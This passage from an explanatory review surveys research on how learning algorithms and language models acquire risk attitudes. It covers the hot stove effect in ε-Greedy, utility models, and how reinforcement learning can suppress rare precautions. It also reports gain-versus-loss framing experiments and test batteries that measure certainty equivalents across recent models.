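The hot stove effect also occurs in software. *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) studies ε-Greedy, a simple and widely used algorithm for repeated choices. In most rounds it picks the option with the best average payoff so far, but with a small probability ε it picks an option at random, which lets it keep learning about the others.

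They proved that when a sure option and a gamble have the same expected value, the probability that ε-Greedy picks the sure option approaches 1. The proof assumes that the gamble's payoffs are symmetrical, that no other option is better than the sure one, and that ε shrinks towards zero slowly enough that the algorithm never stops exploring.

To see why, suppose the sure option pays 0 and we track the gamble's total payoff. While the total is above zero, the algorithm picks the gamble almost every round, so the total changes quickly and soon falls below zero. The algorithm then picks the gamble only when it explores, so the total hardly changes. The total is therefore below zero nearly all the time, which makes the gamble look worse than it is.

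In the long run this bias affects only choices between options with equal average rewards, because ε-Greedy eventually finds an option that is better on average, but that can take a long time. Haupt and Narayanan simulated a choice between a sure 0 and a gamble with rewards anywhere from −1 to 1.2, averaging 0.1, and the algorithm still favored the sure 0 for many rounds.

They also describe two remedies. The first adds a bonus to the estimate of any option that the algorithm has rarely tried, so that a few bad results do not rule it out. With a large enough bonus, the algorithm splits its choices evenly between equally good options. The second gives more weight to payoffs from options that the algorithm was unlikely to choose. It is more fragile, since it needs a lot of exploration and failed in a simulation with a third option. A stronger version of this reweighting makes the estimates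 unbiased, but it produced a risk-seeking algorithm, so removing the bias from an agent's estimates doesn't necessarily make its choices risk-neutral.

An algorithm can acquire a risk attitude without estimating values. *Learning and Risk Aversion* (Oyarzun and Sarin, 2011) studies rules that turn each payoff directly into a change in the probability of choosing an option. In one rule for two options, a payoff of x multiplies the probability of choosing the other option by (1 − α)^x. Suppose α is 0.01, x is in dollars, and the agent starts out equally likely to choose either option. A $100 payoff cuts the other option's probability from 50% to 18%, and a second $100 payoff cuts it to 7%. The second payoff has less effect than the first, just as an extra $100 adds less utility for a risk-averse agent.

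Oyarzun and Sarin proved that if this rule is slowed down to make only a small fraction of each change, it will very probably settle on the option a CARA agent would choose if it knew the odds. With α = 0.01, the matching CARA agent has a risk aversion of about 0.01 per dollar. A rule whose changes are proportional to the payoff is risk-neutral.

They stress that their results have no implications for choices between gambles with known odds. An algorithm could therefore learn to avoid risk in play without having any particular attitude to a lottery it reads about. A questionnaire or price list would not detect this habit.

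### The identification problem

An agent can take more risks after a run of good outcomes without having become bolder. Companies' risk taking varies with their past performance, and researchers had usually attributed this to changing risk preferences. Denrell (2008) showed in *Organizational Risk Taking* that a simple model can explain the pattern if companies merely avoid activities that have gone badly.

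This is an identification problem, meaning that the same data fit several explanations: a change in attitude, beliefs, wealth or goal.

Wealth matters unless the agent is CARA. A common alternative is constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), in which the agent's willingness to risk a given share of its wealth does not depend on how wealthy it is. Its utility function is

u(x) = x^(1 − r) / (1 − r)

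where x is total wealth and r sets how averse the agent is. When r = 1, the function is the natural logarithm of x.

Suppose an agent can stake any amount on a bet that has a 60% chance of doubling the stake and a 40% chance of losing it. With a balance of $100, a CRRA agent with r = 1 stakes $20, and a CARA agent with a = 0.01 stakes about the same. With $1,000, the CRRA agent stakes $200, which is still 20% of its balance, while the CARA agent still stakes about $20, which is now only 2%. Although neither agent's preferences have changed, a researcher who looked at dollar amounts would conclude that the CRRA agent had become ten times as bold, and one who looked at shares of the balance would conclude that the CARA agent had become much more cautious.

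A change in beliefs can look the same as a change in wealth or attitude. Suppose an agent at first values a gamble between $100 and nothing at about $38, and later at about $48. Any of these changes would be enough to explain it:

| What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about the chance of winning (CARA, a = 0.01) | 50% | 60% |
| Balance (CRRA, r = 1, even odds) | $60 | $576 |
| Risk attitude (CARA, even odds) | a = 0.01 | a = 0.0016 |

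A target can have an even larger effect. An agent might have $150 and care only about having $200 at the end of a game. In the last round, it can take a sure $40 or a 20% chance of $60. The $40 would leave it short, so it takes the gamble, even though that is worth only $12 on average. If it had $165, it would take the $40. It switches from extreme risk seeking to caution because it is closer to the target. *Risk attitudes in a changing environment* gives a more general reason for such shifts. In its evolutionary model, good and bad conditions tend to persist, so current options help predict future ones, and the best response to risk depends on both the agent's past and its present state.

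To tell these explanations apart, a study should record every outcome the agent saw and either ask the agent to estimate the odds or state the odds and make them credible. It should also record the agent's balance before each choice and vary it independently of the agent's luck. Otherwise, rich agents will also be the ones that have seen good outcomes, so their wealth can't be separated from their beliefs. This is easy with a language model, because a researcher can present the same history with different balances. The study should also specify when the game ends and whether there is a target. A choice in an announced final round is especially useful, because the agent cannot be gambling just to gather information.

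In *Learning your own risk preferences*, Charness, Chemaya and Trujano-Ochoa had people choose a lottery, roll dice in 24 practice rounds and then choose again. The dice had known odds and the practice was unpaid, so neither new information about the odds nor winnings should explain a change between the first choice and the last.

Another check is to offer the agent an unrelated gamble with stated odds before and after the experience, with the same balance both times. If its choice changes, its attitude to risk may have changed. If its choice changes only for the gamble it has played, a change in its beliefs about that gamble is more likely.

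It also helps to calculate how much the evidence should have changed the agent's beliefs. The coding agent has safely skipped thirty backups, each with a stated 2% risk. If the 2% is correct, the chance of thirty safe skips in a row is still 55%, so the run is not surprising. If the agent initially considered 2% and 0.2% equally likely, the thirty skips should lower its estimate of the risk only from 1.1% to about 0.9%. If it now skips every backup, it has overreacted to the evidence, it was already close to indifferent between backing up and skipping, or something other than its belief has changed.

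### Learning in context and learning by weight updates

A language model can learn from outcomes in context or through training. During in-context learning, the model reads a record of earlier choices and payoffs within one conversation or task, and that record affects its next choice. The model's weights, the numbers that training sets, stay the same, so the effect ends once the record is gone. Training changes the weights, so its effects carry over to new conversations.

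This difference affects the identification problem. When a model's choices change within a context, the model is still the same function from text to choices, so a researcher can edit the text to find out which part affects the choices. After training, the function is different, and a researcher can test for a change in attitude by giving the old and new versions of the model the same described lottery in a fresh conversation.

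A record of past outcomes in the context can change a model's choices without teaching it the odds. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small language models as agents that call software tools. When the transcript contained a failed call and its error message, every model became more likely to write the same call again. When the models took the most likely output at each step, they produced that call word for word in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from the call's presence in the text, regardless of the feedback. This is the reverse of the hot stove effect, and a researcher could easily mistake it for persistence or a taste for risk. To rule it out, a study can include the same call in the transcript with a neutral result.

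A model can also draw different conclusions from the same material depending on whether it reads the material in its context or is trained on it. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash descriptions of fictional celebrities in one of these two ways. When the model had to work backwards from a description to a name, it was almost always right with the text in its context and almost always wrong after ordinary training. Gummadi and Terzi (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught models artificial languages and found that training worked better on strings like those the models had learned from, while the two methods did equally well on unfamiliar ones. Neither study involved gambles, but they give reason to doubt that a model trained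 on a set of outcomes will choose as it would after reading them.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outcomes, resembles learning from partial feedback because the model is rewarded only for actions it tries. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) examined this in small models trained from scratch on a puzzle game. A key normally opens a chest 80% of the time, but in 5% of cases the lock has changed and only a hammer works. If the key fails once, the probability that the lock has changed rises from 5% to 21%, and a second failure raises it to 57%. Switching to the hammer becomes the better choice once that probability reaches about 44%.

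Before reinforcement learning, the models had learned to hedge. They chose the hammer with probability 22% after one failure and 56% after two, close to the true chances that the lock had changed. After reinforcement learning, those probabilities were 10% and 77%. The odds and the evidence were the same, but the models now favoured the better tool more strongly. Someone who read the choice probabilities as beliefs would wrongly conclude that training had changed the models' beliefs about the lock.

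The results were worse when the models rarely tried the hammer at first. When the original training games showed the switch in at most 1 of 232 relevant decisions, the models learned it in none of 90 training runs. Reinforcement learning kept rewarding the key, which usually worked, and cut the models' already small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half. A lack of good experiences with the hammer was enough to cause this, whereas the hot stove effect requires a bad one. With four to eight times as much training, the models did learn to switch in 15 of 20 runs. If the rare action is a precaution, such as checking a backup before deleting a file, the same process could train it away even when it is the better choice.

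## Experiments that word the same choice as a gain or a loss

Rewording a choice does not change the odds, the payoffs or the agent's balance. If a language model then chooses differently, the reason cannot be new evidence or new wealth, so these experiments avoid some of the ambiguity of experiments in which an agent learns from outcomes.

The first tests followed the human experiments closely. Binz and Schulz reported in 2023 that GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, showed a framing effect on short written problems from psychology. In *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023), three chatbots each switched programmes in the disease problem when the outcomes were described as deaths instead of lives saved. One of them, Google's Bard, no longer switched when retested a few months later. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models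 are obsolete and the disease problem is so famous that a model could have learned the usual answers in training.

### Six models and four scenarios

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test. They wrote four scenarios based on the arithmetic of the disease problem. An outbreak threatens 600 people, $600,000 of a reserve fund is at risk, a storm threatens 600 units of city equipment, or a wildfire threatens 600 hectares of forest. The safe option keeps a third for certain, and the risky option keeps everything or nothing. In the outbreak and storm scenarios, the gamble has a one-in-three chance of success, so both options keep 200 people or units on average. In the reserve fund and wildfire scenarios, the chance is somewhere between 10% and 50%. At the midpoint of 30%, the gamble keeps $180,000 or 180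 hectares on average, slightly less than the safe option's $200,000 or 200 hectares.

Every topic appeared in both gain and loss wordings. For example, "200 people are saved for certain" became "400 people will die for certain". Without these mirrored versions, a difference between a gain-worded outbreak and a loss-worded storm could come from the topic rather than the wording. Chandramouli and Gernand also paraphrased each original scenario twice, keeping the numbers and the frame, to see how much the exact phrasing affected the choices. Each model answered each version 30 times under each condition, in a new conversation each time and with the options in random order. This produced 11,519 valid choices.

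All six models date from 2024 or 2025 and answered directly, with a single letter. The table shows how often they chose the safe option when they saw only the scenario, and how the gap between the wordings changed when they could read two, three or four cards with more information. The gaps are in percentage points and were calculated from unrounded figures.

| Model | Safe choices, gain wording | Safe choices, loss wording | Gap | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 3 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
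|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

With no cards, loss wording made every model choose the safe option less often, by 27 to 79 points. Four models went from mostly choosing the safe option to mostly gambling, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the safe option under both wordings.

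These gaps are larger than the 22 points typical of people, but the human figure compares groups of different people, while each of these compares repeated answers from a single model. If a model is nearly indifferent between two options but consistently picks whichever it values slightly more, a small shift in how it values them can change many of its answers. In the choice formula that Ge and colleagues use, the share of safe choices falls from 88% to 12% when β times the difference in value between the safe option and the gamble moves from 2 to −2. A risk-neutral model would be exactly indifferent in the outbreak and storm scenarios, so wording could determine its choice without changing the expected outcome.

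Chandramouli and Gernand kept the safe option at 200 people saved throughout, so the gaps they found between gain and loss wording don't show how much a model would give up to avoid a certain loss. To measure that, a researcher would have to vary the safe option and see whether a model still gambles under loss wording when it could save 250 or 300 people for certain.

### Reading more before choosing

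Each scenario came with seven information cards, covering cost, benefits, timing, reliability, the worst case, side effects and who is affected. Each card had one line about each option. A model first requested cards, up to the limit, then read them and chose an option. The models nearly always requested as many cards as they could.

GPT-4.1's gap between gain and loss wording fell from 62 points to 11 with two cards and 4 with four. With four cards, it chose the safe option 96% of the time even under loss wording. GPT-4o-mini's gap started at a similar 60 points and fell to 36 with two cards, but then rose to 59 with three and 66 with four. With four cards, it always chose the safe option under gain wording but only 34% of the time under loss wording.

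Chandramouli and Gernand treated a gap as negligible only if its whole 95% confidence interval lay within 10 points of zero. GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two were the only combinations, out of 18, that met this standard. Qwen3's gap then grew back to 10 points.

The choice of cards doesn't seem to explain why GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini differed so much, because they opened mostly the same ones when given four. GPT-4o-mini opened both the benefits card, which describes what each option could save, and the worst-case card, which describes what it could lose, in at least 81% of its four-card runs. Its gap across all versions of the scenarios was still 58 points. Stating both halves of the sure outcome removed the framing effect in Druckman's experiment with people, but reading both kinds of wording did not remove it for GPT-4o-mini.

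Part of the improvement in the other models between no cards and two cards may come from a change of format. Without cards, a model answered immediately after reading the scenario, but with cards it took two turns. The format was the same for two, three and four cards, and over that range the gap shrank in four models but grew in Qwen3 and GPT-4o-mini.

The cards also favoured the safe option. Only the benefits card gave a reason to gamble, while others mentioned delays, side effects and wider damage if the gamble failed. The models mostly opened the worst-case and reliability cards, which stress the gamble's downside and uncertainty. Such cards can shrink the gap between the two wordings even if a model remains just as sensitive to wording. For example, if loss wording always divides the odds of a safe choice by eight, odds of 8 to 1 under gain wording become 1 to 1 under loss wording. The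 model then chooses the safe option 89% of the time under gain wording and 50% under loss wording, a gap of 39 points. If the cards multiply the odds of a safe choice by 20 under both wordings, the percentages become 99% and 95%, a gap of only 4 points.

Gemini 2.5 Flash seems to be a case of this kind. Its gap fell from 27 points with no cards to 7 with four, but in a regression based on odds, loss wording reduced the odds of a safe choice about eightfold in both conditions. Gemini's result also doesn't show how the model behaves when it reasons before answering, because Chandramouli and Gernand turned its reasoning off so that all six models would answer directly.

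The gap also depended on the exact wording. With no cards, it varied by 7 to 50 points across the original scenarios and their paraphrases, depending on the model. With cards, GPT-4o-mini's gap still varied by 35 to 48 points. A test with only one wording of one problem could therefore make the same model look steady or erratic.

Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the original scenarios to 198 students, who chose how many cards to open. When students opened at most one card, they chose the safe option 69% of the time under gain wording and 49% under loss wording. When they opened two or more, there was no clear difference. But every student saw the gain-worded scenarios first, and each topic had only one wording, so this is weak evidence that more information makes people less susceptible to framing.

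### High-stakes advice

People who consult a chatbot are more likely to describe one plan and ask whether to go ahead than to ask it to choose between two programmes. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with 240 scenarios about health, money, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights. In one, a user is thinking of putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance that the investment will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not. Each scenario came with four probabilities of success, from 20% to 80%. Seven models answered yes, no or uncertain and rated the risk from 1 to 5.

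The recommendation differed between the gain and loss versions in 2,153 of the 6,644 matched groups (32.4%). In 98% of these changes, one of the two answers was "uncertain". Direct reversals between yes and no occurred in 0.6% of the matched groups. The most common change, with 1,301 cases, was from uncertain under gain wording to no under loss wording. Another 681 went from yes to uncertain.

Loss wording therefore made the advice more cautious, whereas it made models bolder in the tests by Chandramouli and Gernand. The results probably differ because the wording describes different options. In the disease problem, loss wording presents the safe option as 400 certain deaths. In the advice scenarios, it describes only the risky plan, and the prompt doesn't mention what happens if the user does nothing. This is closer to attribute framing, in which a negative description makes one thing look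 worse, than to a choice between a sure loss and a gamble. Neither study shows that loss wording makes models bolder or more timid in general.

Random variation between answers can't explain the result. Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a conversational style and ran each prompt three times on three of the models. Answers to the same wording disagreed 7.1% of the time, compared with 34.3% for answers to opposite wordings.

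The researchers then tried two remedies. The first stated both sides of the probability in a standard form, such as a 60% chance of a positive outcome and a 40% chance of no positive outcome. This cut the share of changed recommendations from 34.2% to 6.7%. The second told the model to work out both probabilities itself and ignore the phrasing, which cut the share only to 22.8%.

The standard form works because it turns the gain and loss versions into the same sentence. The model gets the same prompt twice, and the 6.7% disagreement is about what repeating a prompt produces. Rewriting the prompt this way removes the difference before the model reads it, but doesn't make the model less sensitive to wording. That may be enough for an application whose software can find the probability in a user's message and rewrite it. It will not help when the message describes a risk without a number, or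 when the wording differs in some other way.

Consistent advice isn't necessarily good. Zhang and colleagues note that most of their scenarios have no correct answer, because they leave out what the user values. A standard sentence might bias all the answers in the same direction, for example by always putting the good outcome first, and a test of consistency would not detect this.

### Values, timing and vividness

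Descriptions of a choice can differ in more than gains and losses. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, built a benchmark from 24,070 moral dilemmas, medical triage decisions, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between personal obligations, each with two options. They used other language models to rewrite these in three ways. The first frames the story to favour a value, such as security or independence. The second stresses the short-term consequences of one option and the long-term consequences of the other. The third makes one option more vivid, for example by changing "censor the post" to "hit censor, stopping it from spreading".

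One study tested three small open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured the flip rate, which is how often rewording changed a model's choice. The study also measured flips after ordinary paraphrases with no intended slant. These paraphrases alone changed between 11% and 23% of choices on average, so the effect of gain or loss wording has to be compared with that baseline.

| Type of rewording | Flip rate across the three models | Flip rate for plain paraphrases |
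|---|---|---|
| Values | 36% to 47% | 18% to 22% |
| Timing | 23% to 38% | 16% to 23% |
| Vividness | 9% to 17% | 11% to 19% |

Rewording that favoured a value led to a flip rate 15 to 26 points higher than a plain paraphrase did. For timing, the rate was 7 to 18 points higher. Vividness had no more effect than a paraphrase, so the flips that followed it may just reflect the models' instability.

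The design makes large effects more likely, because Hwang and colleagues first found which option each model preferred and then slanted the rewording towards the other one. The flip rates therefore show how far wording can push a model away from its first choice. The facts are also not always as constant as in the disease problem. In one example, a post with harmful ideology becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". A careful reader could judge the second post less harmful and so have a reason to decide differently.

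The researchers' remedy, VALIGN, has three parts. They give the model a standing instruction to set aside urgency, vividness and emotional pull and be guided by its core values. The other two parts change the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. The researchers add a pattern recorded while the model described its own values, and remove the patterns that had changed most when they varied timing and vividness. The average flip rate fell from 28.6% to 13.2% in Llama, from 32.3% to 21.1% in Qwen and from 21.9% to 18.2% in Mistral. The paper reports Llama's original 28.6% as its overall average.

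Asking the models to be objective raised flip rates to between 51% and 53%, and asking them to reason before answering also made them less stable. A model that answered at random would flip half the time, so these instructions may have disrupted the answers of such small models without making them more sensitive to framing. VALIGN needs access to a model's activations, which users of commercial chatbots don't have. It targets slants in values, timing and vividness, so its success isn't evidence that it would work on gains and losses.

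### Measuring and reducing bias inside the model

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, looked for biases in the answers and activations of language models. Their framing items come from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024). In these items, a model rates something described either by a percentage or by its complement, which is attribute framing, as in the advice study. Huang and colleagues counted an answer as accurate if it matched the model's answer to the control version. Across GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, accuracy on the framing items was 17.7%. Telling the models to rely only on objective facts and expected outcomes raised it to 24.3%.

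Both figures may be very low because the models answered on a scale with many steps, so even a one-step shift could count as an error. The improvement was modest, and the same instruction lowered accuracy from 42.8% to 21.8% on items about trading money now for money later. An instruction that helps with framing could therefore make a model worse at other tasks.

*CogBias* also describes a simple classifier, called a probe, trained on a model's activations to tell biased prompts from neutral ones. It was more than 99% accurate, but the researchers then realised that it had learned to detect an extra instruction found in every neutral prompt. After they gave both sets of prompts the same structure, the probe still reached about 98%, but one set now encouraged a mental shortcut while the other discouraged it. A probe can tell these instructions apart without detecting the bias itself.

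Subtracting the direction associated with a bias from a model's activations reduced biased answers by 26% to 32%. Huang and colleagues report these figures for whole families of biases and give none for framing alone. Subtracting random directions worked almost as well, so the method may weaken many influences on the answer at once. In Qwen, subtracting strongly enough to reduce biases of judgement also lowered performance on other tasks by 19 points.

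### Have models memorised the textbook problem?

A model that has read about the disease problem may just repeat the answers people usually give. If so, its caution in such a test would be weak evidence of how it handles an unfamiliar risk.

Some of Chandramouli and Gernand's results fit this explanation. With cards, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o chose the safe option in at least 96% of runs in every scenario except the outbreak worded as deaths, where they chose it in 73% and 66% of runs, respectively. Without the outbreak scenario, their gaps between the gain and loss wordings were at most 3 points. The models may have recognised the famous problem or reacted to the mention of people dying, but the experiment can't separate the two.

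With no cards, however, the effect also appeared outside the outbreak scenario. All six models showed a gap of at least 23 points even when only the storm and wildfire scenarios were worded as losses. This is evidence against the effect coming from memory of one particular text, but all four scenarios use the numbers 600, 200 and 400, which a model could recognise in a new setting. A scenario with 840 units and a two-in-seven chance would be a better test.

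Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested the explanation more directly on gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The prompts either named the psychological effect under study or presented the same task as routine work, and they used either the textbook disease problem or an invented one, such as a logistics failure. The model showed a framing effect only when the prompt named it, and the effect was larger in the invented scenarios.

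The model seems to have applied what it knew about framing to new material once the prompt mentioned it. If it had been reciting stored answers, the effect should have been weaker in the invented scenarios. Bose points out that naming the experiment may also act as an instruction to show the effect. Users don't name the experiment when they ask for help, so an effect that depends on the name would not occur in normal use. Chandramouli and Gernand did not mention framing in their prompts, but they told the models they were taking part in a decision-making study, which might have had a similar but weaker effect.

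Familiarity may matter more in other models. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gave an AI decision model called Jev an original framing problem and an edited version. Jev chose the safe option every time except in 15 of its 500 answers to the loss version of the original problem. But Jev also returns a probability for each option, and these probabilities changed with the wording. Loss wording raised the probability of the risky option in the original problem but lowered it by about 11 points on average in the edited version. This reversal would be expected if Jev had memorised the familiar problem. The result also shows that choices alone can hide an effect when a model strongly prefers one option.

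### Loss words and arithmetic

Models could also pick up framing effects from ordinary language, without having seen a particular experiment. *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023) makes this argument about GPT-3.5. Although a language model cannot feel a loss, it could learn the consistently different ways people write about losses and gains, and words such as "die" and "lost" would then act as cues.

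*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (Payne, 2025) provides some evidence that framing affects AI caution. Payne wrote new scenarios with three options of equal expected value and gave them to GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 (with and without a thinking step). In a scenario about a championship game, the models took the safest option 89% of the time when the score was tied and the riskiest option 86% of the time when their team was behind. When Payne gave GPT-4o and o3 the choices in purely mathematical form, the effect disappeared.

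But if loss words are cues, they don't always prompt a gamble. In a career change scenario, the models chose the safest option 42% of the time under gain wording and 87% under loss wording, the opposite of the usual effect. In a business merger scenario, the wording made little difference. So a model's learned associations with a topic may matter more than whether the prompt mentions a loss.

Payne's scenarios also changed more than the wording. In the loss version of the championship game, the team is 15 points down with two minutes left. A coach who only cares about winning has good reason to take risks when that far behind. The models may therefore have responded sensibly to a different situation, which would not be a framing effect. The mathematical version is hard to interpret for the same reason, because it removed the situation along with the wording.

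Another possibility is that models fail to work out that the two versions describe the same outcomes. Payne checked how often the models calculated expected values in their explanations and found no clear relationship with the size of the effect. All the options in Payne's scenarios have the same expected value, so even a model that calculates correctly has to choose on other grounds, which can include the wording. To test whether poor arithmetic causes framing effects, researchers would need problems in which one option is clearly better. If a model that can do the calculation still chose the worse option under one wording, poor arithmetic would not explain the effect.

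### Is it a matter of model type?

The largest gaps in gain-loss experiments come from models that answer without reasoning first. Chandramouli and Gernand tested only models of this kind. Ge and colleagues tested 20 models and found that the reasoning models among them were nearly insensitive to gain-loss framing. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) provides similar evidence for emotional framing. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, showed no significant change in their decisions when a case came with an emotional story, although the margins of error were about 10 points either way.

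Reasoning did not prevent framing effects in the advice study, however. Two reasoning models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed their recommendations in 33.4% and 32.6% of matched groups, while GPT-4.1-mini, which answers directly, did so in 29.2%. GPT-4o-mini was the least consistent at 63.3%, so differences between individual models can be larger than any difference between the two types.

The results may conflict because the tasks differ. When a problem states every payoff, a reasoning model can reduce both wordings to the same calculation. Zhang and colleagues' prompts give a probability but no value for success or failure. Even a model that converts a 40% chance of failure into a 60% chance of success must still judge whether that is good enough, and the wording can affect that judgement. If this is right, insensitivity to wording in lottery problems would not carry over to most real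 requests for advice, which rarely state payoffs.

Asking a conversational model to reason step by step also differs from using a model trained to do so. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), four small models explained their reasoning before choosing between options. This strengthened every model's tendency to favour an option because of its position in the list, and in one model it also reversed the direction of that tendency. The effects on risk aversion were mixed.

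The fairest comparison uses the same model with its reasoning on and off, as Payne did with Claude Sonnet 4. Reasoning made little difference in the scenarios with the clearest effects. On a scale from 0 for the safest option to 2 for the riskiest, being behind in the championship game raised the model's average score by 1.80 without reasoning and 1.68 with it. In a border dispute, the increases were 0.64 and 0.56. This doesn't contradict the finding that reasoning models ignore pure rewording, because the situations differed as well as the words. Running Chandramouli and Gernand's mirrored scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning turned back on would be a cleaner test.

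## Test batteries that vary wording, stakes and setting

A framing experiment changes one feature of a choice, while a test battery changes many, such as the layout of the question, the sums at stake, who receives the payoff and how realistic the situation is. Batteries can therefore show where a measured attitude holds and where it does not.

Mikaelson and colleagues, at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, built a test battery that separates two properties. A model is stable if trivial changes, such as reordering the options, don't affect its choices. It is consistent if its choices also survive larger changes, such as switching from tokens to money or from a game to a medical decision. Stability is nearly always desirable, but a model can have good reasons to be inconsistent, since some situations call for more care than others.

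### Rewording the 20-token gamble

In the stability test, the model chose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens. The researchers varied the response format, the order of the options, whether the model saw all eleven sure amounts together or one at a time, and whether it explained its reasoning before answering.

Another 37 structural variants change the prompt's form but keep its information. For example, "50% chance" becomes "5 in 10 times", or the prompt is written in the voice of a drill sergeant or a lawyer. The 31 semantic variants are the original prompt and 30 versions with added information, such as that it is a Tuesday, that the user's poker group will see the answer, or that the model gambled last time and it worked out well.

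Fifteen OpenAI models took the test without the structural and semantic variants. Among the full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The trend was less regular among the smaller models, but by GPT-5.6 all three sizes were within half a token of risk neutrality.

Mikaelson and colleagues call 9.49 perfectly risk-neutral, although the gamble's expected value is 10. They do so because the sure amounts rise in whole tokens, and a risk-neutral model that takes the sure 10 when the options tie scores about 9.5. The same model would score about 10.5 if it gambled in a tie and about 10 if it picked at random. Any score between 9.5 and 10.5 is therefore compatible with risk neutrality, including GPT-4.1 mini's 10.02, which the researchers describe as risk-seeking.

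Four leading models from different companies were also tested on the structural and semantic variants. The table shows, in tokens, how much their certainty equivalents varied. The first row shows a standard deviation and the other rows show the largest difference between any two versions, so higher numbers mean less stability.

| What varied | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Grok 4.6 |
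|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same prompt repeated) | 0.312 | 0.030 | 0.002 | 0.034 |
| Structure | 0.860 | 0 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Added information | 0.907 | 0 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Order of the options | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sure amounts together or separate | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Response format | 0.431 | 0.185 | 0 | 0.022 |

Opus 5 is by far the least stable model in Mikaelson and colleagues' figures, although they write that it is substantially more stable than the others. Its certainty equivalent moved by almost a token and a half when it saw the sure amounts together instead of separately.

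Despite the zeros for the other models, a few variants could still have changed their choices, because the rows for structure and added information cover only the 80% of variants with the least variation. Some of Opus 5's sensitivity may be reasonable. One addition makes the tokens convertible into computing credits and another makes them useless, and either could change the tokens' value to an agent.

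### Steady because they calculate

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are more stable because they increasingly calculate each option's expected value and choose the higher. That calculation gives the same answer however someone words the question. If this explanation is right, stability is not evidence of caution, because a model that chose this way would consistently take any gamble with a slightly higher expected value, however bad the worst outcome.

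The older models were closer to risk neutrality when the sure amounts appeared together and when the models wrote out their reasoning. Both conditions make the calculation easier, so these results support this explanation.

The second finding comes from the models' written explanations. The researchers compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families, and had two judge models read all 13,538 replies that chose the option with the lower expected value. Most models stated an expected value in at least 93% of these replies, and the figure was rarely wrong. The older models could calculate expected value, but they more often based their choice on the story instead. Among replies that chose the option with the higher expected value, the share that ignored the story altogether rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. Stated reasons may not be the real ones, but the models' choices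 changed in the same direction, with the newer model departing from expected value less often in six of the seven families.

A model can also be steady without maximising expected value. Models played safe in three of the researchers' scenarios where the low outcome had a stated, drastic consequence, such as a bridge closing or a bank being seized. Rewording these scenarios moved the models' certainty equivalents by only 1% to 6% of the range between the lowest and highest amounts. Models were also cautious in three scenarios where the low outcome was just a smaller quantity, such as less revenue or fewer trips, but rewording those moved their certainty equivalents by 15% to 24% of the range.

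The researchers tentatively propose that a model is steady when a situation suggests one clear rule, either to maximise the average or never to cross the threshold. The test used only six scenarios, but the result suggests that caution survives rewording better when the prompt specifies what will go wrong. Users who ask for help with a risky task often won't know what will go wrong or won't mention it.

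### Larger sums

If newer models maximised expected value, the size of the bet wouldn't affect their choices. Mikaelson and colleagues tested this with gambles whose expected values ranged from $10 to $10 million. Each paid either half or one and a half times its expected value.

GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10 but gave up about 8% of the expected value at $10 million. Over the same range, the share given up rose from about 5% to 15% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. Only two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality throughout. The prompt stated the gamble's expected value, so poor arithmetic can't explain the caution. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, whose choices barely changed with rewording, doesn't maximise expected value as a general policy.

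An agent with one fixed utility function can behave as these models do, although Mikaelson and colleagues describe them as inconsistent across stakes. A CRRA agent with r = 1 has utility equal to the logarithm of its wealth. If it has about $6 million apart from the gamble, it will give up 8% of the expected value at $10 million and practically nothing at $10, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. Sonnet 5's 10% at $10 is harder to explain, because the same kind of agent would have to own only about $3. In either case, a test with small sums would underestimate the model's caution with large ones.

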